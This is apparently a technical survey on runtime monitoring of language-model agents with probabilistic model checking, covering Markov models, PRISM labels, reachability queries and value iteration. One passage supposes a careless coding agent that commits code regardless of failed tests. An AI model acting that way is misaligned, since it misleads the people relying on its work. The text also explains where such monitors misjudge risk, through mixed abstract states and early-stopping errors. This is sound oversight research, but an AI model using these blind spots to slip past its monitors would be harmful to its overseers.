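# Specifying agent success and failure for runtime monitoring with probabilistic model checking

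## Agents, traces and Markov models

Probabilistic model checking computes how likely a system is to behave in a specified way. An engineer supplies a mathematical model in which every step has a probability, describes the behaviour of interest in a formal language, and runs a program called a model checker to compute the behaviour's probability. Engineers have used the technique on network protocols, self-adaptive software and robots. Since 2025, researchers have also applied it to AI agents while they run. A program follows the agent, locates its current situation in a model learned from logged runs, and computes the probability that the run will succeed. This probability is meaningful only if someone has defined which situations count as success.

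### Runs and traces

An agent, here, is a system that carries out a task through a sequence of tool calls, such as searching a code base, editing a file and running a test suite. In most current agents, a large language model chooses each call. The model takes the task and the history so far as input and outputs the name of a tool and its arguments. The tool runs, its result is added to the history, and the process repeats. The run ends when the agent stops, something breaks, or the run reaches its limit on steps, time or money.

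A trace is the record of a run. *AgentLTL* (2026), a framework for checking whether agents follow procedures, defines a trace as a finite sequence of calls, each with a tool name, arguments, a result and a position in the sequence. *TriCEGAR* (Koohestani, Görpelioğlu and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a sequence that starts with a state and alternates between states and tool calls, where a state is a snapshot of the agent's memory variables, control flags, tool inputs and observations. The difference matters because a Markov model needs states, and a list of calls has none until someone decides what to record between the calls.

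Two runs of the same task can end differently even if nobody has changed the agent. A language model usually samples its output from a probability distribution, so one prompt can lead to different tool calls, or to the same call with different arguments. Tool results also vary. For example, *AgentGuard* (Koohestani, 2025) describes an agent that decides to run a test suite, which may then pass, fail or time out. Small differences also accumulate, since a misleading search result early in the run stays in the history and affects later calls. According to the paper, the agent may therefore pick the wrong tool in an ambiguous context, repeat steps without progress, commit code without testing it, or drift when somebody changes the prompts or the tools. Even an agent with sound underlying logic can occasionally fail in these ways, so one successful test run is weak evidence about the next run.

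### What a runtime monitor does

A runtime monitor is a program that observes a run in progress and can intervene in it. It receives the stream of events (tool calls, results, changes to the agent's memory). Its information is partial because its designer has to choose which events to record and how to summarise them. When it detects trouble, it can warn a person, halt the run, or re-prompt the agent by adding a description of the risk to the language model's next input.

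*ProbGuard* (Wang and Wei, 2025) illustrates prediction with a household agent. A user asks the agent to prepare dinner, it turns on the stove, and then a second request sends it to the front porch for a package. The safety rule is that the agent must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. A monitor that only checks the current state against the rule reacts when the ten minutes have passed or are about to. A predictive monitor computes the probability at each step that the run will stay safe, and acts when that probability falls below a threshold. If the threshold were 0.9 and the computed probability 0.86, it would alert the agent while there was still time to go back and turn off the stove.

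Verification before deployment, by contrast, tries to establish something about all the runs a model allows, including runs that nobody has observed. For example, *Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models* (2026) builds a Markov chain from a neural sequence model, checks the chain for individual inputs, and examines whether the verdicts together support a guarantee for the whole population of inputs. The difficulty for agents is that the world outside the model changes. Koohestani points out that a proof from before deployment may no longer hold once the agent interacts with real conditions.

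A monitor checks the run in progress and proves nothing about paths that no run has taken. Its forecasts are only as good as the model behind them. In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) reviewed 38 studies and judged runtime monitoring the most mature way to enforce safety on language-model agents, though its guarantees cover only single steps or short horizons. They also gave seven of their nine principal claims the lowest certainty rating, so "most mature" here means relative to other methods in a young field.

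### Markov chains and Markov decision processes

A partial trace can show that an agent has broken a rule, but usually not whether its task will succeed. In *Successful Swarms*, Gu, Hunt and colleagues note that conventional monitors for fleets of delivery drones handle rules about single agents well, but that finite observations are rarely enough to determine whether a mission will succeed. To predict success, the monitor needs a model of what may happen next.

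The simplest such model is a discrete-time Markov chain (DTMC), often just called a Markov chain. It has a finite set of states and, for each state, a list of probabilities for the next state, which add up to 1. These probabilities depend only on the current state.

A hypothetical coding agent has three states: *working*, *success* and *failure*. At each step from *working*, it stays there with probability 0.6, moves to *success* with probability 0.3 or moves to *failure* with probability 0.1. *Success* and *failure* are absorbing states, which means that a run never leaves them. A run therefore stays in *working* for some number of steps and eventually enters *success* or *failure*.

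A Markov model assumes that only the current state affects what happens next. This is a strong assumption for language-model agents, which choose each call based on the whole history. An agent that has just started and one that has tried the same failing edit twenty times are both in the "working" state, but their chances of success probably differ. A modeller can account for this by adding information to the state, such as a count of failed edits, but this makes the model larger and means it needs more data.

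A Markov chain also combines the agent's choices and their outcomes into a single set of probabilities, whereas a Markov decision process (MDP) separates them. Each state of an MDP offers one or more actions, and each action has its own probabilities for the next state. Suppose the coding agent in *working* can either run the tests, with the probabilities given above, or submit its work untested, which leads to *success* or *failure* with probability 0.5 each. A strategy, also called a policy, is a rule for choosing actions. Fixing a strategy turns the MDP into a Markov chain. For example, "always run the tests" gives the chain above.

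The probability that the agent eventually succeeds depends on its strategy. It is 0.75 if the agent always runs the tests, 0.5 if it submits at once, and 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.6 if it tests once and then submits if it is still *working*. The highest probability over all strategies, written Pmax, is 0.75 here, and the lowest, Pmin, is 0.5.

The model's builder decides what the choices in an MDP represent. In the MDPs of Koohestani and colleagues, the actions are types of tool, the open choice represents the monitor's uncertainty about which tool the agent will pick, and the probabilities describe the outcome of using it. Wang and Wei use a Markov chain, which combines the agent's choice and the tool's outcome into one probability. The chain's predictions therefore assume that the agent will keep behaving as it did in the recorded runs. The MDP gives a range of values, and the upper end may come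 from a strategy that the real agent would never follow.

### Abstract states and labels

Snapshots of a real agent rarely repeat exactly. If each distinct snapshot were its own state, most states would appear only once in the logs, which is too little data to estimate what usually follows them. An abstraction function solves this by mapping each concrete state to one of a finite number of abstract states, so that the model treats many snapshots as the same.

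Wang and Wei abstract the concrete state using predicates, which are yes-or-no questions about it. The abstract state is the list of answers. The two predicates "the stove is on" and "the agent is in the kitchen" give four abstract states, and the model leaves out everything else about the household. In general, *n* predicates can give up to 2ⁿ abstract states. In their household example, the probability of moving from "stove off, agent in the kitchen" to the state with the stove on is 31/184, or about 17 per cent.

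A label is a true-or-false property attached to an abstract state, such as "success", "failure" or "unsafe". Several states can carry the same label, and together they form a target set, which the system has some probability of reaching. In the toolset PRISM, the user specifies such a set by writing an expression over the model's variables, and the set contains every state in which the expression is true, according to *Property Specification* in the PRISM manual. The mathematics does not determine which expression to use, and Wang and Wei assume that domain experts define what counts as unsafe.

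### What goes into a model checker and what comes out

A probabilistic model checker takes two inputs, a model and a property. The two tools that matter most for agent monitoring are PRISM and Storm. A model in the PRISM language is a short text made of commands, each with a condition (the guard) and a list of probabilities with the changes they bring about. The three-state chain looks like this:

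```
dtmc
module agent
  s : [0..2] init 0;   // 0 working, 1 success, 2 failure
  [] s=0 -> 0.6:(s'=0) + 0.3:(s'=1) + 0.1:(s'=2);
  [] s>0 -> 1:(s'=s);
endmodule
label "success" = s=1;
label "failure" = s=2;
```

The primed variable `s'` is the value of `s` after the step. The second command keeps a finished run in its current state, which makes *success* and *failure* absorbing. *The Probabilistic Model Checker Storm* (Hensel, Junges and colleagues, 2020) reports that Storm also accepts models in this language, along with several others. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026) says Storm's Python interface makes it easy to integrate with other software. A monitor can therefore pass an updated model to the checker automatically.

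The property is a formula in a temporal logic, a formal language for statements about how a run unfolds over time. The usual one for these models is probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL). The query at the centre of this subject reads:

```
P=? [ F "success" ]
```

The query `P=? [ F "success" ]` means "what is the probability of eventually reaching success?" `P` stands for probability, `=?` marks the value to be computed, `F` means "eventually" (from "future"), and `"success"` is the label. For the three-state chain started in *working*, the answer is 0.75, because a run that leaves *working* is three times as likely to go to *success* as to *failure*. Replacing `F` with `G`, which means "always", gives the probability that the run stays inside a set of states. A safety monitor needs this form to compute the probability that the run never enters an unsafe state.

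A user who wants a verdict can replace the question mark with a bound. For example, `P>=0.7 [ F "success" ]` is true of the chain. The original PCTL has only these bounded statements, and the tools add the numerical query.

For an MDP, the user asks for `Pmax=?` or `Pmin=?`. According to PRISM's *The P operator*, these are the maximum and minimum probabilities over all strategies, and the tool can also output a strategy that achieves the optimum. A bounded statement about an MDP is true only if it holds under every strategy. For example, `P>=0.7 [ F "success" ]` is false for the coding agent with two actions because submitting at once succeeds only half the time.

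All these answers are about the model. Whether 0.75 is also roughly right for the agent depends on where the 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 came from and on what the label "success" covers.

### From hand-written models to agent monitors

Hansson and Jonsson published PCTL in 1994, Bianco and de Alfaro treated models with choices in 1995, and the PRISM manual still cites both papers for the exact meaning of its formulas. For a long time the models were mostly hand-written descriptions of systems with built-in randomness. Typical examples in the PRISM team's lecture slides are the random waiting times in wireless networks and Firewire, and the way devices pick a network address at random. *Formal Specification and Analysis of Autonomous Systems under Partial Compliance* (Morse, Araiza-Illan and colleagues, 2016) models a domestic robot in this way at the design stage. The robot shares a 7 × 7 grid with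 a person who suffers from memory loss. The model assigns probabilities to the person's wandering and leaves the robot's moves as open choices. PRISM then computed how likely the robot was to serve the person within given limits on speed and time, taking between ten seconds and a minute per check on an ordinary PC. The number of states grows exponentially with the number of variables, and the paper concludes that computational demands had so far made model checking "unsuitable for runtime verification".

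Keynote slides from ICSOC (2013), a conference on service-oriented computing, list a 2009 paper on adapting a model's parameters at run time. In *Self-adaptive Software Needs Quantitative Verification at Runtime*, Calinescu, Ghezzi and colleagues (2012) argued that critical software which reconfigures itself needs continual checking, and described a framework that incorporates PRISM. Gerasimou (2016), in *Runtime Quantitative Verification of Self-Adaptive Systems*, treated such checking as part of a control loop that starts from observations of the running system. Exhaustive checking can be too slow for large models. When Gu and colleagues modelled five delivery tasks, the model had about 1,100 states with one drone and 12 billion with five. They sampled simulated runs of the model instead of searching it exhaustively, and got answers within one second and within 2 per cent of the exact value.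 Models of a single agent with a handful of predicates are far smaller. Starting in 2025, AgentGuard, TriCEGAR and ProbGuard were among the first systems to apply run-time probabilistic model checking to language-model agents, using transition probabilities learned from the agent's own traces.

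## Writing success and failure as sets of states

A model checker accepts any set of states as a target, so an engineer has to turn "the agent fixed the bug" into a condition that a program can evaluate on a log. The engineer chooses which variables to log, writes the outcome as a true-or-false condition on them, labels the abstract states where the condition holds, and makes those states absorbing.

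### From logged variables to a target set

At each tool call, TriCEGAR records the values of selected variables, which Koohestani and colleagues sort into three groups. Goal variables hold the context of the task, such as an issue identifier or the user's request, and do not change during a run. Checkpoint variables are simple workflow flags such as `testsPassed`. State variables hold statistics and artefacts, such as step counters, exception counts and the size of code changes. In the prototype, a developer selects the variables by configuration. Outcomes can be defined using only the selected variables, so this selection limits which outcomes the monitor can predict.

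The next step is to write the outcome as a predicate. For a coding agent, Koohestani and colleagues suggest that success may require the tests to have passed and the change to be committed, while failure may correspond to a budget violation or a terminal error. With invented names for the failure variables and an invented limit of 50 steps, the two outcomes look like this in PRISM:

```
label "success" = testsPassed=true & committed=true;
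label "failure" = steps>50 | terminalError=true;
```

According to PRISM's *Properties Files*, a label is a name in quotation marks paired with an expression that evaluates to true or false. It can be defined in the model file or in the separate file of queries. An engineer can therefore redefine success without rebuilding the model, as long as the model's states contain the variables that the new definition uses. A query can also use an expression directly. For example, the query `P<0.1 [ F<=100 num_errors > 5 ]` in the PRISM manual checks whether the probability of more than five errors within 100 steps is below 0.1.

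Gross and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers Using Model Checking as an Oracle*, define an MDP with a labelling function *L*: *S* → 2^*AP*, where *S* is the set of states and *AP* is a finite set of atomic propositions. The function maps each state to the propositions that hold there, so the target set for success is {*s* ∈ *S* : success ∈ *L*(*s*)}. Fischer (2025), in *Runtime Verification for LTL in Stochastic Systems*, treats each proposition as the set of states that satisfy it, without a labelling function. Both versions make "success" a name for a set of states, and the model checker uses that set regardless of what the name means.

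Koohestani and colleagues contradict themselves about which variables define success and failure. In their description of state capture, checkpoint variables label the success and failure states, but in their description of the MDP, success and failure are predicates over goal variables. The second version cannot be right as written, because they define goal variables as immutable. A condition on variables that never change is either true or false for the whole run, so it cannot mark the moment an agent succeeds. Their example also uses `testsPassed`, which they list as a checkpoint variable. Failure needs more than checkpoint variables, though, because a budget violation depends on a step counter, which is a state variable.

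They add that such predicates support reachability queries "without introducing an explicit reward model". This is correct for the queries they use, because the probability of reaching a set depends only on the transition probabilities and the set, so nobody has to assign a reward value to a passed test. Their formal definition of the MDP does include an optional reward or labelling function.

### Why outcomes should be absorbing

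An agent can keep acting after it satisfies the success predicate. For example, it might commit a tested patch, then tidy up some code and break the tests. This run still satisfies the query `F "success"` because it entered the target set once. Making the success state absorbing is consistent with this query, since the modelled run then stops at its first success. If the developer cares about the final state, the predicate needs another condition, such as a flag that the agent has stopped.

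For failure, the choice changes the computed number. If failure is not absorbing, a run that passes through a failure state and later reaches success still adds to the probability of success. An engineer who wants to leave the model alone can put the restriction into the query with the "until" operator, written `U`:

```
P=? [ !"failure" U "success" ]
```

This asks for the probability that the run reaches success and has visited no failure state before then.

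*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) presents TraceToChain, a program that fits a Markov chain to agent traces. The chain has one absorbing state for success and one for fatal failure, and each intermediate state has its own probability of exiting to either. The question is whether a run reaches success before failure. Every completed run in the log is already labelled with its outcome, so no predicate is needed. This suits outcomes that no logged variable shows, such as the result of a hidden test suite run afterwards. However, a monitor cannot detect from the log alone that a live run has just succeeded.

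### Conditions on the labels

Success and failure must not overlap. The two labels above overlap because an agent that commits its tested patch at step 51 satisfies both. The probabilities of success and failure can then add up to more than 1, and a monitor may report a high chance of each. The developer has to give one outcome priority, for instance by adding `& !"failure"` to the definition of success.

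In PRISM's own example of labels, a state is "safe" if the temperature is at most 100 or the alarm is on, and "fail" if the temperature is above 100 and the alarm is off, so every state gets exactly one of the two labels. This doesn't suit a task with a goal, because an agent that is still working would count as having failed. Unfinished states need to carry neither label. Two sets can overlap when one is meant to refine the other. In a data-transfer protocol from the PRISM benchmark suite, one target set contains the states where the sender does not report a successful transmission, and a smaller set inside it contains those where the sender reports that it is uncertain. A similar label could mark the states where an agent has stopped without knowing whether its payment went through.

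Every ending also needs a label. An agent may stop because it could not reproduce the bug, or wait for a user who never answers. If no predicate covers such an ending, the model may contain a state with no outgoing transitions, called a deadlock. PRISM by default adds a transition from the state to itself and prints a warning, which makes it an absorbing state that is neither success nor failure. Suppose that, in the earlier three-state chain, half of the 0.1 chance of failing at each step is really a chance of giving up. The probability of eventual success is still 0.75, but that of failure falls to 0.125. The other 0.125 belongs to runs that gave up, and a monitor that looks only at failure misses half of the runs that go wrong. The following query finds them:

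```
P=? [ F ("deadlock" & !"success" & !"failure") ]
```

PRISM's built-in label `"deadlock"` also covers states that the tool has repaired. The answer should be 0. If it is not, PRISM can show a path to such a state.

A missing ending does not show up as a deadlock if the abstraction puts the last snapshot of an abandoned run in the same abstract state as snapshots from which other runs continued, because that state has outgoing transitions. Suppose 100 runs reach such a state, where 50 are abandoned and the other 50 commit and succeed. Koohestani and colleagues estimate each transition probability by dividing the number of times a tool call led to a given state by the number of times the agent made that call. The 50 abandoned runs made no further call, so the calculation omits them and the model gives success a probability of 1, although only half the runs succeeded. Recording a final "stop"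 event for every run would prevent this.

TraceToChain handles completed runs correctly because each one adds a count for success or failure to its last intermediate state. Runs that were cut off contribute only the transitions seen before the cutoff. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* notes that this can make the exit probabilities too low when many runs are cut off, and reports that fewer than 10 per cent of runs were cut off in its own case study. Whether a run that exhausts its step limit counts as cut off or failed depends on how the specification treats budgets.

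### Abstract states that mix outcomes

A label applies to a whole abstract state, but the predicate that defines it is evaluated on concrete snapshots. The label is well defined only if the predicate has the same value for every snapshot in the state. If 70 snapshots satisfy it and 30 do not, labelling the state "success" counts 30 unsuccessful snapshots as successes, and leaving the label off omits 70 successful ones.

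TriCEGAR does not guarantee this agreement. Its abstract states are the leaves of a decision tree built from yes-or-no tests on the logged variables, and the learning procedure chooses the tests that best predict the next tool call. Koohestani and colleagues chose to predict the next call because it always appears in the logs, so nobody has to label outcomes. But the procedure may leave out a test that strongly predicts the outcome if that test does not help predict the next call.

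Suppose, for example, that a careless agent commits its code whatever the tests show. Among 100 snapshots taken just after a test run, 70 have `testsPassed = true` and 30 have `testsPassed = false`, but the next call is `git_commit` in all 100. Splitting on `testsPassed` doesn't help predict the next call, so the procedure can leave all 100 snapshots in one leaf. The runs end after the commit, so the final snapshots have no next call to predict either. A single leaf for committed code can therefore contain 70 successes and 30 commits of broken code.

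If an agent edits the code again after failed tests, its next call depends on the test result, so the tree would probably split there and avoid this problem. The abstraction is therefore most likely to put successes and failures in the same leaf when the agent ignores the information that distinguishes them, which is also when a monitor would be most useful. This reasoning is based on the splitting rule, not on evidence of how often such leaves occur in practice.

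There are a few ways around this problem. In their appendix, Koohestani and colleagues mention that the tree could instead classify snapshots by whether the rest of the run violates the property. The tree would then learn from outcomes, but someone would have to supply them for the training runs. A developer could also make the tree split on the outcome predicates first and learn the remaining splits. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues avoid the problem in ProbGuard by taking the abstraction predicates from the safety property itself. Two snapshots in the same abstract state then have the same values for every predicate the property depends on, so they always get the same label. But the states may leave out information that helps predict what the agent will do next.

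Koohestani and colleagues describe the last part of the translation, the "dynamic translation of high-level properties to the induced model labels", as ongoing work. One idea is to use property templates that attach to logged variables such as "tests passed". Another is to learn the label predicates from traces when no variable shows the outcome. For now, a developer presumably has to connect the predicates to the leaves by hand, and redo this whenever the system rebuilds the tree.

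If a language model writes the predicates from a plain description of the task, they may be syntactically valid but mean the wrong thing. Dantas and colleagues report that, on one benchmark, only 24.8 to 34.2 per cent of translations from natural language into PDDL, a formal language for planning problems, had the right meaning. These figures do not apply directly here, because describing a whole planning problem is much harder than combining two flags. A label can also meet every condition above and still be wrong about the world, for example if the test suite does not test for the bug.

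### Safety as avoidance

"The agent never does anything unsafe" looks like a different kind of requirement from "the agent succeeds", because there is no state at which a run has finished being safe. It still reduces to a target set. Every run either enters the unsafe set at some point or never does, so

P(G ¬unsafe) = 1 − P(F unsafe).

Wang and colleagues write the requirement as **AG** ¬unsafe in computation tree logic (CTL), a logic without probabilities in which **A** means "on all paths". This formula is either true or false in a given state, so it has no probability. They therefore remove the **A** and compute the probability that a path satisfies the remaining condition, **G** ¬unsafe.

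In an MDP, taking the complement swaps the maximum and the minimum, so the lowest probability of staying safe over all strategies is 1 minus the highest probability of reaching the unsafe set. For a warning rule, Koohestani and colleagues suggest a threshold on Pmin of failure, which is the probability of failure under the tool choices most favourable to the agent. The monitor then warns only when even the best choices leave too much risk. A cautious monitor would use Pmax of failure instead.

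An agent can avoid failure without succeeding. An agent that does nothing can have a safety probability of 1, so a task monitor needs target sets for both success and failure.

### Turning a deadline into a violation state

Some rules involve time, so a single snapshot does not show whether the agent has broken them. A car standing at a green light might have been there for one second or for twelve. In the stove example, Wang and colleagues handle this by adding a third predicate, "the elapsed time has reached the limit", to "the stove is on" and "the agent is in the kitchen". This makes the label exact, but the forecast is still coarse because an agent that left the kitchen a minute ago and one that has been away for nine minutes fall in the same abstract state, so the chain gives both the same risk.

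For traffic laws, which they tested in a driving simulator, Wang and colleagues count the steps explicitly. The rules have the form

G (φₛ ⇒ F[0,*K*] φₜ),

which means that whenever the trigger φₛ holds, the response φₜ must hold within *K* steps. A small automaton keeps track of the deadline. It has a state *idle*, states *wait*(*K*) down to *wait*(0), and an absorbing state *viol*. It reads the labels of each new state of the Markov chain and moves as follows:

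| Automaton state | Labels it reads | Next automaton state |
|---|---|---|
| *idle* | trigger holds, response does not | *wait*(*K*) |
| *wait*(*i*) | response holds | *idle* |
| *wait*(*i*) with *i* > 0 | response does not hold | *wait*(*i* − 1) |
| *wait*(0) | response does not hold | *viol* |
| any other case | | no change |

One countdown is enough even if the trigger occurs again during the wait, because a response satisfies every open obligation and the oldest has the earliest deadline.

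The automaton then runs in step with the Markov chain. A state of the combined model, called the product, is a pair (*s*, *q*) of a chain state and an automaton state. When the chain moves from *s* to *s*′, the automaton moves to the state the table gives for the labels of *s*′. The automaton's move is deterministic, so the transition probabilities stay the same. The deadline rule becomes "never reach *viol*", and the monitor can compute its probability as it would for any other safety property.

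One rule requires the car to start moving within 100 steps once the light is green and no vehicle or pedestrian with priority is ahead. A step is one control cycle of 100 milliseconds, so the deadline is 10 seconds. The automaton for a deadline of *K* steps has *K* + 3 states, here 103. An abstraction of four predicates has at most 16 states, so the product has at most 1,648, which is small for a model checker. The same construction would work for a coding agent that must run the tests within three calls of editing a file.

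The published definition allows one step too many for a response. With *K* = 2, a trigger at step 0 and no response, the automaton enters *wait*(2) at step 0, *wait*(1) at step 1, *wait*(0) at step 2 and *viol* only at step 3. The rule is already broken at step 2, but a response at step 3 would still return the automaton to *idle*. Starting the countdown at *wait*(*K* − 1) would fix this for any *K* of at least 1. The extra step hardly matters for a deadline of 10 seconds, but one of the rules requires an emergency stop within two steps, and the extra step extends that deadline from 0.2 to 0.3 seconds. The automaton also starts in *idle* and reads labels only from the second state of the run onwards, so it misses a trigger that holds only in the first. The released code may handle both points differently.

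### What target sets on the original states cannot express

The countdown is needed because the original states do not record how long the car has been waiting. Rules about order and number, such as "never commit unless the tests have run since the last edit" or "send at most three emails", have the same problem. A run that followed the rule and a run that broke it can reach the same state, so no choice of target set can distinguish them. Adding a flag or a counter to the state solves this. Success can also depend on history. Dantas and colleagues define a safe success rate that counts a task only if the agent completed it correctly and satisfied the safety property throughout. Predicting that outcome requires the final state to record whether the agent ever violated the property.

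Counters do not help with requirements on runs that go on forever, such as Fischer's examples "*p* holds infinitely often" and "every request is eventually answered". No finite part of a run can settle either requirement, because an unanswered request might still be answered later. He cites earlier work in which a conventional monitor could never decide 43 of 97 formulas drawn from a collection of common software specifications.

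The probability of satisfying such a requirement can still be computed through reachability. The method translates the formula into a deterministic Rabin automaton, which accepts or rejects an infinite run according to which automaton states the run visits infinitely often, and combines this automaton with the Markov chain. In a finite chain, a run ends up with probability 1 in a bottom strongly connected component, a group of states that it never leaves and in which every state can be reached from every other. The automaton's acceptance condition determines whether each component of the combined chain is good or bad, and the probability of satisfying the requirement is the probability of reaching a good component.

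Fischer illustrates this with the requirement that a run eventually stays among the states *b*, *d*, *e* and *f*. In his example chain, a run can settle into alternating between *d* and *e*, which meets the requirement. It can also settle into a component that contains *f* and *g*, which violates the requirement because the run keeps returning to *g*. Reaching *f* therefore doesn't indicate success, even though *f* is a permitted state. The target set comes from analysing the graph of the combined model and could not have been written as a predicate on one snapshot. The automaton's number of states may also grow doubly exponentially with the length of the formula.

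Most agent tasks end, so they do not need this machinery. Dantas and colleagues evaluate safety properties on finite traces for this reason. On a finite run, "every request is eventually answered" means that no request is open when the run ends, which one flag can record. An assistant that runs indefinitely may need the infinite-trace version.

### A coding agent with four states

A small bug-fixing agent, with invented probabilities, puts the steps together. Its log contains four flags, and they define four abstract states:

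| State | Condition on the log | Label |
|---|---|---|
| *Explore* | no patch applied, nothing committed, no terminal error | none |
| *Patched* | patch applied, nothing committed, no terminal error | none |
| *Success* | tests passed, change committed, no terminal error | success |
| *Failure* | terminal error | failure |

In *Explore*, the agent can call `write_fix` or `search`. Calling `write_fix` produces a patch with probability 0.6, leaves the agent in *Explore* with probability 0.3 because the patch does not apply, and causes a terminal error with probability 0.1. Calling `search` reads some code and always returns to *Explore*. In *Patched*, the only call is `run_tests`. With probability 0.5 the tests pass and the tool commits the change in the same step. With probability 0.4 they fail and the tool discards the patch, which takes the agent back to *Explore*, and with probability 0.1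 a terminal error occurs. In PRISM, the model is:

```
mdp
module coding_agent
  s : [0..3] init 0;   // 0 Explore, 1 Patched, 2 Success, 3 Failure
  [write_fix] s=0 -> 0.6:(s'=1) + 0.3:(s'=0) + 0.1:(s'=3);
  [search]    s=0 -> 1:(s'=0);
  [run_tests] s=1 -> 0.5:(s'=2) + 0.4:(s'=0) + 0.1:(s'=3);
  [done]      s>1 -> 1:(s'=s);
endmodule
label "success" = s=2;
label "failure" = s=3;
```

The labels do not overlap, because *Success* requires that no terminal error occurred. A run can end only in *Success* or *Failure*, and both states have labels. The tool commits only code that has passed its tests, so no state mixes tested commits with broken ones. But there is no budget yet, so an agent that keeps calling `search` stays in *Explore* forever and never reaches either label.

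## Computing the probability of reaching a target set

The bug-fixing agent can call `search` forever, so its chance of success depends on its strategy. Suppose it never searches and always calls `write_fix` in *Explore*. This strategy turns the MDP into a Markov chain, and two linear equations give the probability of success. Model checkers use equations of the same form for models with millions of states, but usually approximate the solution.

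### Solving a Markov chain

The computation starts with the graph of the chain, which shows the possible transitions without their probabilities. Forejt, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, in *Automated Verification Techniques for Probabilistic Systems*, give the procedure for MDPs. For a Markov chain with an absorbing target set, it comes down to three steps:

1. Start with the target set and add every state that has a transition into the set, until the set stops growing. The states left outside cannot reach the target, so their probability is 0.
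2. Take all the states that can reach the target and remove any state that has a transition out of this group, until the group stops shrinking. The states that remain reach the target with probability 1.
3. For every other state *s*, write the equation *x*(*s*) = Σ *P*(*s*, *s*′) · *x*(*s*′), where the sum runs over the next states *s*′, and solve the equations together.

With *Success* as the target, step 1 gives *Failure* the probability 0. Step 2 removes *Explore* and *Patched*, because both can lead to *Failure*, and leaves only *Success* with probability 1. Two equations remain:

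*x*(Explore) = 0.3 · *x*(Explore) + 0.6 · *x*(Patched)

*x*(Patched) = 0.4 · *x*(Explore) + 0.5

Substituting the second equation into the first gives *x*(Explore) = 0.54 · *x*(Explore) + 0.30, so the probability of success from *Explore* is 0.30/0.46, or about 0.652. In each round of work, the agent writes a fix and tests it if it applies. A round ends in success with probability 0.30, in failure with probability 0.16, and back in *Explore* with probability 0.54. The probability of failure is therefore 0.16/0.46, or about 0.348. The two probabilities add to 1 because this agent is certain to finish eventually.

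Without the graph search, the equations may not have a unique solution. If the agent always calls `search`, the equation for *Explore* is *x* = *x*, which every number satisfies. Step 1 finds that *Explore* then has no path to *Success* and assigns it probability 0.

The solution also gives the probability from every state at once. For example, the probability of success from *Patched* is 0.761. A monitor whose model stays fixed during deployment, as in ProbGuard, could therefore solve the equations once and look up the value for the current state at each step. TriCEGAR updates its model between steps, so it has to solve them again after each update.

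### Adding the agent's choices

For an MDP, the equation takes the best or worst of the actions available in a state. For the maximum probability it becomes

*x*(*s*) = max over actions *a* of Σ *P*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) · *x*(*s*′),

and for the minimum, "min" replaces "max". These are the Bellman equations. The graph search changes too. When looking for states with a maximum probability of 0, the algorithm adds a state to the growing set if at least one action can lead into the set. For the minimum, it adds the state only if every action can.

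This difference explains two of the results for the bug-fixing agent. The `search` action never leaves *Explore*, so the minimum version of the search never adds *Explore*, and Pmin is 0 whether the target is *Success* or *Failure*. The transition probabilities of `write_fix` do not affect either result.

For the two maxima, Forejt and colleagues use the fact that some strategy reaches the optimum by always choosing the same action in the same state. The example has only two such strategies, "always write a fix" and "always search". Searching forever reaches neither outcome, so writing fixes gives both maxima. The full results are:

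| Query | From *Explore* | From *Patched* |
|---|---|---|
| `Pmax=? [ F "success" ]` | 0.652 | 0.761 |
| `Pmin=? [ F "success" ]` | 0 | 0.5 |
| `Pmax=? [ F "failure" ]` | 0.348 | 0.239 |
| `Pmin=? [ F "failure" ]` | 0 | 0.1 |

The minima from *Patched* are above 0 because the agent has to run the tests once before it can go back to searching.

Larger models have too many strategies to list. Linear programming avoids listing them by turning each action into an inequality. To find Pmax(success), the solver minimises *x*(Explore) + *x*(Patched) subject to

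*x*(Explore) ≥ 0.3 · *x*(Explore) + 0.6 · *x*(Patched)

*x*(Explore) ≥ *x*(Explore)

*x*(Patched) ≥ 0.4 · *x*(Explore) + 0.5.

The second line represents `search` and holds for any values. Minimising matters because the Bellman equations for a maximum can have several solutions, and the smallest solution gives the true probabilities. In the example, 1 for *Explore* and 0.9 for *Patched* also satisfy the equations, because `search` lets the value of *Explore* depend on itself.

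Policy iteration is another option. It starts with any strategy, solves the resulting Markov chain, and switches to a better action wherever there is one. If the initial strategy is to always search, the values are 0 for *Explore* and 0.5 for *Patched*. Calling `write_fix` once would raise the value of *Explore* to 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, so the algorithm switches to `write_fix` and solves again, which gives 0.652. Now `search` also has the value 0.652, because it leads back to a state with that value. The algorithm must switch only to a strictly better action, or it could return to searching forever. A program that reads the best strategy off a table of maximum probabilities needs the same care with ties.

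### Value iteration and its stopping rule

Linear programming can give exact answers, but Forejt and colleagues found that it did not scale to the models in their comparison, with 166,000 to 1.9 million states. Tools mostly use value iteration, according to *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy* (2021). This method starts with 1 for the target states and 0 for all others, then repeatedly computes the right-hand side of the Bellman equations from the previous values. After *n* rounds, each value is the best or worst probability of reaching the target within *n* steps. For Pmax(success), the values for *Explore* begin 0, 0, 0.3, 0.39, 0.489, 0.540 and rise towards 0.652.

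The algorithm usually stops when no value changes by more than a small number ε between two consecutive rounds. The values can change this slowly while still being far from the correct probabilities.

For example, suppose an agent polls a build job ten times a second. Each poll finds that the job has succeeded with probability 0.0003, that it has failed with probability 0.0001, and otherwise that it is still running. The true probability that the job eventually succeeds is 0.75, and the average job takes about four minutes. With ε = 0.001, the first round raises the value from 0 to 0.0003, a change smaller than ε, so the algorithm stops and returns 0.0003. If the algorithm instead measures the change relative to the previous value, it stops after roughly 840 rounds with a value of about 0.21, still well below the true probability.

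Quatmann and Katoen (2018), in *Sound Value Iteration*, showed the problem in PRISM and Storm, using a small MDP for which the correct answer was also 0.75. With ε set to one millionth, both tools returned 0.7248, an error about 25,000 times ε. Lowering ε to one hundred-millionth gave 0.7497, but a user who did not know the correct answer could not have told how far off either result was.

Stopping early always underestimates the probability, because the values approach the answer from below. For a success query, this makes the agent look worse than it is in the model. For a failure query, it makes the agent look safer, as does a monitor that computes the probability of staying safe as 1 minus the probability of reaching an unsafe state. Agent models with very short steps seem most at risk of this error. One example is ProbGuard's driving model, which uses steps of 100 milliseconds and whose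 behaviour Wang and colleagues describe as strongly persistent.

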